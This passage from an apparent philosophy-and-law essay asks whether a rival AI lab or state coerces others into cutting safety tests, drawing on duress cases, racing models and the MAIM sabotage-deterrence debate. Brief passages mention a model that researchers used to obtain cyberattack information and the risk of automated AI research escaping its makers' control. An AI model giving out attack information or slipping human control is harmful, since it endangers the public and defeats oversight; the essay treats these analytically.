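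*Tuttle* is a narrow exception, since few people run a business only to ruin someone. American courts generally recognize a privilege to compete, and California's courts hold that a competitor loses it only by using means that are wrongful apart from the interference itself.

### Blackmail and the threat of a lawful act

A may lawfully do some things that it may not threaten to do. Suppose A discovers that B hid a serious security breach from its regulator, and says it will report the breach unless B grants it a cheap license to some of B's data. Like the person who threatens to report a crime unless the offender enrolls in a clinical trial, A is combining two acts that are each permissible. But it is probably also committing blackmail, which English law defines as making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" to gain something or to cause someone a loss.

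Legal scholars find it hard to explain why the combination should be a crime, and call this the paradox of blackmail. Some, such as Walter Block, conclude that blackmail should be legal. James Lindgren's "Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail" (1984) argues instead that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to other people. The regulator and B's customers have an interest in hearing about the breach, and A offers to sacrifice that interest in return for a benefit to itself. This explanation works well for hidden crimes, but it is less convincing when the secret is merely embarrassing and nobody else has a stake in it.

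On Lindgren's account, A's release date differs from a secret about B. If A says, "Drop your lobbying or we release in January," it is bargaining with its own timetable, which it may normally set as it likes. The message starts to resemble blackmail only if an early release would be dangerous, because A would then be bargaining with other people's safety.

### Lawful-act duress

Courts face the same problem in contract law when someone agrees to a deal because the other side threatened to do something lawful. English judges can treat this as "lawful-act duress", but they rarely do. In a 1982 case about a union that had blacklisted a ship, Lord Scarman explained that a threat of lawful action can amount to duress, depending on what the person making it demands.

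In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1993, the cigarette distributor Gallaher delivered a load to the wrong warehouse, and thieves took the cigarettes before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher honestly believed that the buyer, CTN, was already responsible for the goods, so it billed CTN. When CTN refused to pay, Gallaher threatened to stop selling to it on credit, which Gallaher was free to do for any reason. CTN paid and later sued to get its money back.

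CTN lost, although by then Gallaher accepted that CTN had never owed the money. Lord Justice Steyn called this an unattractive result but said that the law required it. He did not rule out lawful-act duress between companies, but he thought that finding it here would be a radical step and would make commercial bargaining too uncertain, since companies could reopen settlements long after making them.

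The UK Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Pakistan International Airlines Corporation v Times Travel* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agency, made most of its money selling tickets for the airline, which was the only one flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. After travel agents began claiming unpaid commission, the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract and cut the agency's ticket allocation. It offered a new contract on condition that the agency give up its claims. Times Travel signed but later tried to get out of the deal.

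According to Lord Burrows, a victim of economic duress must prove that the threat or pressure was illegitimate, that it caused the victim to sign, and that the victim had no reasonable alternative. This test is close to Wertheimer's theory. Both sides accepted that the pressure had caused Times Travel to sign and that the company had no reasonable alternative, so the judges had to decide whether the pressure was illegitimate. All five found that it was not. The airline was entitled to end the contract and genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission.

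The judges disagreed about what the result would have been if the airline had known it owed the money. Lord Burrows would have found duress if a company deliberately made the other side more vulnerable and then used that vulnerability to make it give up a claim the company knew was good. Lord Hodge, joined by the other three judges, thought this was not enough. He found only two situations in which English courts had granted a remedy for lawful-act duress. In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime, as when a bank obtained a mortgage from a father by hinting that it might otherwise prosecute his son for forgery. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to put the claimant in a weak position and then force them to drop the claim. For example, a businessman named Ting used forgery and false evidence to obstruct his company's liquidators until they gave up their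 claims against him.

Lord Hodge's reasons were largely about the role of judges. English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against exploiting superior bargaining power, and he thought Parliament rather than the courts should decide when hard bargaining goes too far. He accepted that this leaves some objectionable conduct unchecked. The limits on a judge's role need not apply to a moral theory of coercion, so a company's conduct could be wrongful in Wertheimer's sense even if Lord Hodge would uphold the resulting contract.

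The hypothetical dishonest airline also shows a problem with the moral baseline. If Times Travel refuses the proposal, it loses future tickets, to which it had no right, and keeps its claim for commission. It therefore seems no worse off than morality requires, which would make the proposal an offer. We can call the proposal a threat only if we hold that the airline may stop selling tickets for many reasons, but not to escape a debt it knows it owes. If the airline would have kept selling tickets had it not had that purpose, then Times Travel's moral baseline includes the tickets, and refusing would leave it below that baseline.

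### Deceit, malice and improper demands by Lab A

Deceit is the easiest wrong to establish. Suppose A announces a March release that it knows it cannot deliver, hoping that B will rush out an unfinished model. If B cuts its testing because it believes the announcement, A has wronged B and shares the blame. But A has tricked B without coercing it, because the announcement has no condition attached. A might instead lie to customers about how carefully it tested its own model. B could fairly complain about losing business to a lie, but this would not be coercion either, because A would not have made B a proposal.

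Malice is harder to assess. Suppose A gives its model away in order to bankrupt B and plans to withdraw it once B is gone. The judges in *Tuttle* would probably have called this a wrong, but the majority in *Allen v Flood* would not. Philosophers disagree too. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's reasons for acting usually affect how we should think of that person, and only occasionally whether the act is permissible. On that view, A's malice would be a reason to think badly of A but might not put B below its moral baseline.

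Even someone who thinks that malice can make competition wrongful should want good evidence of malice. Buck had no evident business reason to run a barbershop at a loss. AI developers often sell below cost to gain users, so a low price is weak evidence that A is trying to destroy B. A's managers may also enjoy watching B struggle while wanting the best model for ordinary commercial reasons. Their case would differ from Buck's, since Tuttle alleged that Buck's sole purpose was to ruin him.

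An improper demand fits Wertheimer's theory better, because the theory requires a proposal. If A says, "Withdraw your complaint about our safety record or we release in January," the fact that the release is lawful does not excuse the demand. A regulator needs to hear such complaints, and A is trying to silence B. A demand that B stop selling in a particular country would also be improper, because competitors may not divide up markets between them. But the harm would fall mainly on customers, so B would still have to explain why the demand wronged B.

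A could also exploit a weakness that it created. Suppose A proposes a joint slowdown that it does not intend to follow. B gives up the computing capacity it had reserved, and A buys it. A then offers to rent it back if B drops a lawsuit against A that A knows it would lose. Lord Hodge might well find duress, because A used deception to put B in a weak position. But "creating a weakness" has to mean more than competing well, because every successful company makes its rivals more vulnerable. Under either judge's test, a company that does so honestly and demands nothing has not committed duress.

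Ordinary scaling has none of these features. A trains a larger model, describes it truthfully, sells it for its own benefit and asks B for nothing. B may lose as much money as it would if A had tried to ruin it, but B cannot point to a wrong that A did to it in particular.

### Cutting off a rival's access

AI developers also buy from one another, so A can put pressure on B in particular by withdrawing models or chips that B depends on. Releasing a better model, by contrast, changes the market for everyone.

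In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a programming tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had recently bought. It set a cut-off date of November 12 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would comply with its service agreements (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*). Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) described the decision as an escalation of the feud between OpenAI and Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI had failed before a jury earlier that year.

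If OpenAI gave its real reason, it cut off a customer because it did not trust them. If the feud was the real reason, OpenAI may have acted spitefully. Neither motive would by itself make the cut-off coercive, because a cut-off with no demand attached is not a proposal.

Now suppose A owns the data centers where B trains its models and also takes a share of B's sales, so A, unlike most rivals, has a reason to want B's new model out early. A tells B that it will give the chips to another customer unless the model is on sale by March. This is an explicit proposal, and it pushes B to do what B's managers say they were forced to do.

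If A has a contract to supply the chips until December, its proposal is a threat to break that contract and is plainly wrongful. If the contract ends in February, A has a much better defense. Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020), in *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, considered a similar case, in which an insurer charges customers more unless they share data about their behavior. They pointed out that on Wertheimer's theory this is almost never a threat, because customers have no moral right to most private insurance at a particular price. The main exception is an insurer that has promised to keep its prices stable. By the same reasoning, a lab with no contract has no right to a rival's chips, so A is only offering to renew on demanding terms.

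Loi and colleagues thought this made Wertheimer's test too narrow for their purposes, and used a predictive baseline instead. They also repeated an objection from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in which a guard tells a justly imprisoned man that he will lose his entertainment privileges if he tries to escape. Most people would call that a threat, although the prisoner has no right to the privileges. A defender of Wertheimer could agree that it is a threat in the ordinary sense and reply that the guard has done nothing wrong. B could then call A's message a threat too, but would still have to show that A did something wrong before it could shift the blame to A.

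B might have a moral claim against A because of how it came to depend on A. Suppose that A persuaded B to give up its other cloud suppliers by assuring it of chips for the whole year, and made its demand only when B could no longer switch. Even if no contract included the assurance, A owes B the chips, or at least enough time to find others, because B relied on it. B's moral baseline then includes continued access, so A's proposal is a threat. An English court might still refuse to call it duress, because A is not asking B to give up a legal claim.

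The contrast with scaling is weaker when chips are scarce, because A may want B's chips back to train its own next model. As with the employer and the union vote, A is warning B rather than threatening it if A would take the chips whatever B did. B's complaint would then depend on whether A had promised it the chips.

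## Checking whether the wrong left the pressured lab no reasonable alternative

Suppose that Lab A's scaling is wrongful because A skipped safety tests that it owed the public, and that A made B some proposal, since B's claim fails without one. B's managers must still show that the pressure on them came from A's wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competitors face pressure to cut their safety testing when one company does so to release sooner. But that pressure comes from the early release, and a company can also release early because its engineers are good.

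### Lost customers and shared danger

A may take B's customers, and A's model may cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including B. In this example, the risk of catastrophe is what makes A's conduct wrongful, but B hurries because it fears losing customers, whom it had no right to keep.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model that helps to separate the two. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stood to gain. With illustrative numbers, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. A shared limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

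Gan then explains the labs' speed by asking how much a month of delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. If labs were merely impatient and ignored the danger they impose on one another, they would reject only delays that improved safety by less than 0.75% a month on Gan's scale. The racing labs reject delays that would improve it by as much as 8.3% a month, and the prize has to account for the difference. Gan assumed the racing speed and inferred how much the prize must matter, so these figures do not measure the motives of real companies. They do show how a lab can be exposed to a catastrophe and still be racing almost entirely for customers.

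The danger is, if anything, a reason for B to slow down. Racing adds the risk from B's model to the risk from A's. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing would also leave the world less time to work out how to control advanced AI, and would divert resources from safety research. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so B cannot remove the danger by slowing down on its own. B therefore has a grievance against A, but this does not give it a reason to shorten a test.

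B's managers might answer that the world is safer with a careful lab at the frontier than with A there alone. That may be true, but the argument works only while B is more careful than A, and B has just cut its test from six months to six weeks.

### A wrong done to someone else

B may have a complaint even if A's skipped tests wronged the public rather than B, because a threat to wrong one person can coerce another. A robber who points his gun at a bystander and tells a pedestrian to hand over her wallet coerces the pedestrian, just as he would if he pointed the gun at her. Wertheimer's proposal condition usually concerns the recipient's own rights, so one has to explain why it covers this case. One could say that the proposal is wrongful simply because shooting the bystander would be wrong, or that the pedestrian has a right not to have to pay to save a stranger's life.

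Lab A could make a similar threat. If A told B, "Drop your lobbying or we release in January without testing," B might give in to protect the public, and A might well have coerced it. But the pedestrian saves the bystander by handing over her wallet, whereas B saves nobody by cutting its own test. So a threat to the public could coerce B into dropping its lobbying, but could hardly coerce it into endangering the same public.

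A's wrong against someone else might still leave B worse off through the market. Suppose the robber uses the money he stole from the bystander to open a shop across the street from the pedestrian's, and makes her poorer by undercutting her prices.

Judges disagreed about a case much like this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anza v. Ideal Steel Supply Corp* (2006). Ideal and National sold steel products in Queens and the Bronx. Ideal alleged that National charged cash customers no sales tax and hid this by filing false tax returns, which let it lower its prices without earning less on each sale. Ideal sued under a federal racketeering law that compensates businesses for injuries caused by certain crimes.

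The majority rejected Ideal's main claim. National had defrauded the State of New York, but Ideal lost sales because of National's low prices, which the majority called "entirely distinct" from the fraud. A court would also have had to work out how much of the price cut came from the fraud, and how many of Ideal's lost sales came from that part of the cut. Justice Breyer reached the same result by arguing that ordinary competition, such as offering lower prices or better products, breaks the link between a crime and a competitor's losses. Justice Thomas disagreed because he thought the unpaid tax itself allowed National to undercut Ideal. He also thought the majority had confused an injury that is hard to measure with one that is indirect.

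Thomas's reasoning seems better suited to a moral question than the majority's. The majority wanted to keep courts out of complicated calculations, but that doesn't suggest National wasn't responsible for Ideal's losses. It also relied on the state to pursue its own claim, and if A's duty to do its tests was only moral, there may be no regulator who can do the same. But even if Thomas was right, he showed only that a wrong to the public can injure a competitor, since National took Ideal's customers without coercing Ideal into anything.

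### The six-month lead

So A's wrong could be the source of the pressure on B. An example shows what B would have to prove. Suppose A releases its model on January 1, and B will be ready on July 1 if it runs its full test. Two months of A's six-month lead came from better engineering, and four came from skipping tests it had a duty to run. If A had run those tests, it would have released on May 1, and B would have been two months behind.

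The next question is whether, without the wrong, B could have finished its test and kept enough customers and funding to carry on despite a two-month lag.

| Longest lag B could bear | If A had run its tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two months | B would still have had to cut its own test | A's wrong did not make the difference |
| At least two months, but less than six | B could have finished its test | A's wrong made the difference, and B must show that it had no other way out |
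| Six months or more | B could have finished its test | B could have finished it anyway, so the choice condition fails |

If B could not have withstood even the two months A gained through good engineering, B would have had no reasonable alternative even without the skipped tests. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* contrasts a cancer patient who agrees to treatment with someone whom an assailant threatens to kill unless he gives a kidney to the assailant's sister. Only the assailant's victim gives invalid consent, because another person's coercion narrowed his choices. Lawful competition would have narrowed B's choices as much as A's wrong did.

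Courts do not always require a wrong to have been decisive. In the 1960s Alexander Barton, who managed an Australian property company, signed a deed under which the company would pay its chairman $140,000 and buy out his shares. The chairman had threatened to have him killed, but Barton may also have had business reasons to sign. In 1973 a majority of the judges in the Privy Council, the London court that heard the appeal, let him out of the deed. They held that it was enough for the threats to be one of his reasons, even if he might have signed without them. English judges are generally stricter about economic pressure and ask whether the victim would have agreed anyway. The stricter rule seems right for B, because otherwise B could blame A for a cut that B would have made even if A had done nothing wrong.

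B also cannot blame A for the whole cut. A gained four months by skipping tests, and B could have made up for that by cutting its own test to two months. B tested for only six weeks, which let it release in mid-February, about six weeks after A. If A had done nothing wrong, B would have released two months after A. The last two weeks or so of the cut therefore put B in a better position than fair competition would have.

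Although A's wrong accounts for four of the six months of B's lag, it may have caused more or less than two-thirds of the pressure. If most large customers sign yearly contracts in March, B may lose very few sales from a lag that ends in February but most of the year's sales from one that ends in April. B's managers would need sales forecasts or contract dates to compare B's prospects with and without the wrong.

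They may also have reacted to something other than the lag. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop AI safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. People chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, although the evidence for this was less consistent. The experiment was designed to test the effects of the size of the risk and players' attitudes to risk, but the results supported neither hypothesis. Both patterns come from later exploratory analyses, so someone should test them again.

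If managers behave like these players, seeing A skip tests might push B to cut corners even when B could reasonably wait. A's wrong would then help explain B's decision, but B would still have had a reasonable alternative, just as every player could have kept choosing the safe option.

### What counts as a reasonable alternative

Suppose B could have borne two months but not six. Then A's wrong made the difference, and the remaining question is whether B had any other reasonable option.

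How hard B found the pressure to resist does not show whether it had a reasonable alternative. As *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* points out, an offer of a million pounds for a sofa may be harder to refuse than a threat of a beating, but only the threat would make the sale invalid. Loi and colleagues use a definition on which coercive proposals make some options "ineligible for rational choice". Waiting six months while a rival took its market can be a bad business decision and still be what B ought to do, even though B's managers might say that no rational company would wait.

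In one English case, a company really had no alternative. Kafco imported baskets and had a contract to supply them to Woolworths, and a haulage company, Atlas, had agreed to deliver them. Atlas then realized it had underestimated the size of the cartons. In November 1986 it sent an empty truck and stated in a letter that the truck would leave empty unless Kafco agreed to pay more. Kafco would have gone broke without the Woolworths contract, so it signed. The court later held that Kafco did not have to pay the extra charge.

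Kafco gave up only its own money, whereas B gave up testing that protected other people. Wertheimer's choice condition takes account of what giving in would involve, so B must face a greater loss from refusing than Kafco did before it can say it had no reasonable alternative. How much greater depends on the testing B gave up. If the last few months of testing would mostly have repeated earlier checks, it may be unreasonable to expect B to go bankrupt for them. If they would have shown whether the model helps people build weapons, B should accept a very large loss rather than skip them.

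B's alternatives include releasing later, serving a narrower market, seeking an agreement with A, asking for regulation and leaving the frontier altogether.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Amazon's cloud service offered it as a "gated research preview" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). B could similarly sell to a few customers whose use it can supervise while it finishes testing. This is a reasonable alternative if those customers pay enough to keep B going and the main danger is misuse by the public. It helps less if the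 danger is that B will lose control of the model.

An agreement would deal with the pressure more directly, but B cannot make one alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Shared methods might let B finish its test sooner without weakening it. But cooperation on safety would not necessarily slow anyone down. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe if the labs are free to race. Gan also notes that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

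Governments can act faster than managers may expect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Amazon researchers used it to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that on June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for everyone. The government acted on national security grounds, so B could not count on the same response to a complaint about skipped tests. Still, B loses little by reporting what it knows and continuing to test while it waits for an answer. If B will run out of money before the answer comes, reporting A is still worth doing but does not give B a reasonable alternative.

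Leaving the frontier is the most expensive alternative. B could build products on other companies' models or train smaller ones. Its investors would lose money and some of its staff might lose their jobs, but nobody would die, whereas the pedestrian might die if she kept her wallet. B's claim therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the shortened test was. If it exposed many people to serious harm, even closing the company could be a reasonable alternative in Wertheimer's sense, and B's claim would fail even though A had wronged the public and caused the pressure.

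### What it costs to fall behind

In most cases B would not have to go that far, because it could release later and accept the losses. There is some evidence about how large such losses are.

Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, then had to withdraw it for almost three weeks. Yet the company's revenue more than doubled, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to over $11.5 billion in the second, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic might have earned more without the delays, but they clearly did not ruin it. It could also keep selling its other models during the suspension, according to a company statement that Willison quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). And in April it was holding back its most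 advanced model by choice, whereas B would be holding back a model while its customers could already buy a better one from A.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is closer to B's. According to a report quoted by Willison, OpenAI started the year slowly, but its annualized revenue jumped 35% in the third quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. If customers switch that readily, B would lose sales while it finished its test but might win many customers back afterward, provided it had enough money to last until then.

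A company that depends on AI for its income can also overtake a leading rival. Josh You and Lynette Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, while OpenAI's had already reached $13 billion by August of that year. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's was reportedly $65 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's lower revenue in 2025 does not mean that its models were six months behind. Looking only at companies that caught up also leaves out any labs that fell behind and never recovered.

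Meta has attracted users despite lagging in model quality, so people evidently do not always choose the company with the strongest model. In August 2026 its model scored 54 on an index of model intelligence, against 61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). That tied Meta for third place among American labs. Yet more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

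That does little to show that B could have waited. Muse handles tasks such as filling out forms and paying bills for free, so new accounts don't necessarily bring in revenue. Meta can afford this because it has other income. According to Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), Meta has lost more than $85 billion since 2021 on Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, and still planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026. A lab that depends on model sales and continued investment could attract just as many users and run out of money before any of them paid.

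B's own records would be better evidence than any of these companies' results. If B had enough cash to last until September, it could have finished its test and released in July. B probably could not have completed the six-month test if its investors had agreed in writing, before A released anything, to withdraw their money unless B had a new model on sale by April. B would then have to explain why it tested for six weeks when that deadline left it about three months.

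## Applying the test to a state's AI program

Governments can make the same claim as Lab B's managers. Suppose companies in State A, with their government's support, train the world's most capable models. State B responds by waiving the safety tests it had required of its developers, and its leaders say that A left them no choice. To show coercion on Wertheimer's theory, they must show that A made a wrongful proposal, and whether a proposal was wrongful depends on what A owed B.

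### What one state owes another

The International Court of Justice heard a similar complaint in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined Nicaraguan ports. It defended itself partly by pointing to Nicaragua's military buildup, which it considered excessive and a sign of aggressive intent. The Court declined to assess the buildup, holding that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise".

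If a state may enlarge its army without breaching a duty to its neighbors, it may presumably also train AI models for hospitals and software companies. State A therefore starts with a liberty much like Lab A's, and can give up part of it by signing a treaty or making a promise.

The Court also said that a state wrongly intervenes in another's affairs when it uses coercion over choices the other may make freely, such as its choice of economic system. But it did not think the United States had done this by ending aid to Nicaragua, cutting its sugar quota by 90% and then banning trade. By that standard, a state that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival is probably not coercing it, even if the refusal harms the rival's AI program.

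Ten years later the Court gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some governments had argued that merely possessing them is an unlawful threat of force. The Court answered that possession may suggest a readiness to use them, and that deterrence works only if others believe in that readiness. But whether possession is lawful, it said, depends on the use the state has in mind. Rasmussen (2025) explains in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be unlawful in the circumstances, so a state may threaten to defend itself. The Court's examples of unlawful threats included threatening force to make another state follow or abandon "certain political or economic paths".

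So A does not threaten B merely by having a model that would be useful in a war. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that the court would not say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defense, when its survival was at stake. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence might claim to face such a case.

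Some lawyers think states already owe one another more than the Nicaragua judgment suggests. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. If its argument is right, A may breach a duty by leaving its developers unregulated, even though it has signed no treaty on AI.

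Such a duty would help State B more than Lab A's duty to the public helped Lab B. If Lab A owed its tests to the public, Lab B would have trouble explaining why skipping them wronged Lab B in particular, but State B can say that the people in danger include its own citizens, whom it has a duty to protect. Its leaders would still have to show that they waived their own tests because of this danger. If they waived them because they feared losing exports or military influence, they have the same problem as Lab B's managers.

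### Just fear and a neighbor's growing power

Legal permission does not settle what A morally owes B, and philosophers who write about war have long asked when one state's strength wrongs another. In the best-known modern answer, *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished a "just fear" of attack from unease about a neighbor's growing power. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century jurist, would have let states go to war over such growth if the neighbor had also shown signs of greed or ambition and refused to give guarantees. Walzer thought this permitted too much, because the soldiers on the other side might be doing nothing threatening.

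He proposed instead that a state may strike first only under a "sufficient threat", which has three parts. The other state must show a clear intent to injure. It must be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous. And waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk. Boasts by political leaders are not enough. The military preparations typical of an arms race are not enough either, unless they break a limit the two sides have formally or tacitly agreed on.

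Walzer's main example is the Six Day War of 1967. That May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer insisted that fear alone gives a state no right to strike. He doubted that Egypt meant to start a war, but he thought Israel's fear was justified because Israel really was in danger and Nasser intended to put it there. Historians still argue about how great the danger was.

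On this view, a civilian AI program gives State B no just fear. It may make A richer and, in time, better armed, but A is not preparing to injure anyone. However, B may be unable to tell whether A's program is civilian. A model that is better at writing software is usually also better at finding flaws in other people's software, and a developer can improve both abilities without aiming at either. This uncertainty gives B a reason to gather intelligence and ask questions, but it is not evidence of hostile intent.

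Even a military program does not by itself give B a just fear. If A builds models to pick targets or break into enemy networks, it is doing the sort of thing states do in any arms race. B's position changes if A builds such systems after agreeing not to, or combines them with other signs of hostility, such as moving troops to B's border.

A declared bid for dominance comes closest to meeting Walzer's conditions. Suppose A's president announces that A will use AI to gain the power to disarm B, and A then builds the data centers to do it. A has stated an aim directed at B and is actively preparing to achieve it. If A's success would leave B unable to defend itself, waiting would also be dangerous. But politicians who promise to "win the AI race" have not announced a plan to disarm anyone. Even a government that openly wants to be the strongest may want to deter attacks rather than launch them,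 so B would need evidence of what A plans to do with its lead.

Some writers think the lead alone justifies fear, because no superpower could trust a rival's promise not to use an overwhelming advantage. Walzer would say this repeats Vattel's mistake, though he was writing about armies that a state could still resist after they had grown. His conditions also don't cover a program that might escape its makers' control, since an accident involves no intent to injure. If such a program wrongs B, it does so by putting B's people at risk, not by threatening to attack them.

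### The proposal to deter superintelligence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes how states might respond to a bid for dominance. A state that feared a rival was about to obtain superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Each side would hold back because it knew the other could do this. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each can destroy the other even after being attacked.

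The sabotage would come in steps, so that a rival could back down before the damage became severe. A state might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centers. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the last step is wider hostilities that endanger things unrelated to AI. The threat of sabotage is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A country that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, or lose control of what it had built.

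Much of the criticism is that the threats would not work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves by small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. They also doubt that a state would believe the threat, because carrying it out would risk war. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that each side would watch the other so anxiously that it might start a war by mistake.

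Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a superintelligence race would be dangerous whether or not anyone adopted their plan, and that states would consider sabotage anyway. They want governments to make the danger more manageable by discussing red lines, setting up inspections and agreeing on how sabotage would escalate. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

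These practical disputes also affect the moral question. A state that claims self-defense has to show that force is necessary and has some chance of success. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage only delays a rival by a few months, the risk of war is harder to justify. And if B cannot reliably distinguish a recursion from ordinary software development, it may attack a program that A had every right to run.

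### How the roles reverse

Unlike silent scaling, a threat of sabotage is plainly a proposal. Suppose State B, which has complained about the pressure of State A's progress, tells A, "If you let AI systems take over your AI research, we will disable your data centers." B has stated a condition and a consequence, and it chose the consequence to make A's plan less attractive. If A gives up its plan for that reason, B has coerced A on Nozick's account.

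On Wertheimer's theory, it also matters whether A's program was wrongful. If A was free to automate its research, then its moral baseline includes working data centers. B proposes to leave A below that baseline, so the proposal condition holds. If A was trying to gain the power to subjugate B, and B is permitted to use sabotage to prevent that, then A had no claim that B leave the data centers alone. B would be like the police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon, and its threat would not coerce A in the sense that matters for consent and blame.

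Both sides of the published debate use the word "coercive" without settling whether building AI can itself be coercive. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression" and that the unilateral and coercive act is the bid for dominance. Wertheimer could accept the point about self-defense if the bid really is an attack in the making. He would not accept that the bid itself is coercion, because a state that silently builds a superintelligence has not yet told anyone to do anything. It may be committing a serious wrong other than coercion, and it may issue ultimatums once it can enforce them.

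A wrongful program does not make every threat against it permissible. Suppose A has neglected safety tests that it owed to other countries, and B threatens to destroy A's power stations unless A runs the tests. A ought to run them, but its citizens still have a claim to electricity. B could perhaps permissibly threaten to disrupt the untested training run, because that would end the danger with much less harm. B's threat therefore meets the proposal condition unless A's program is wrongful and the threatened action is a permissible response to it.

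Threats made to get information are harder to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, since B would need the inspections to know whether A had done anything that justified sabotage. To avoid this problem, B might have to threaten A's other assets, and MIRI notes that states have reason to resist "this sort of blackmail". If A's program turns out to be civilian, B will have used a threat of force to get something that A did not owe it. B's honest worry may reduce the blame B deserves, but on Wertheimer's theory it does not make A's consent to the inspections valid.

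Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which covers agreements reached in this way, resembles Wertheimer's test. It makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. As with the proposal condition, the force must be unlawful, so a peace treaty that a victim of aggression imposes in self-defense can stand. The force must also have caused the agreement. According to *Bombs for Bargains* (Najandimanesh 2026), the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention's articles, did not require force to be the only cause, or one without which the state would have refused. This standard is closer to the lenient rule in Barton's case than to the strict one that English judges apply to economic pressure.

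Article 52 covers much less than the ordinary idea of coercion. Rasmussen recounts that Soviet-bloc and developing countries wanted it to include economic and political pressure, and that industrialized democracies opposed them. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties compromised by limiting the article to armed force and adopting a separate, nonbinding declaration that condemned pressure "in any form". A treaty on AI would therefore be valid if B obtained it by withholding chips, but might be void if B obtained it by threatening missile strikes. It is unclear whether secretly corrupting a training run counts as armed force.

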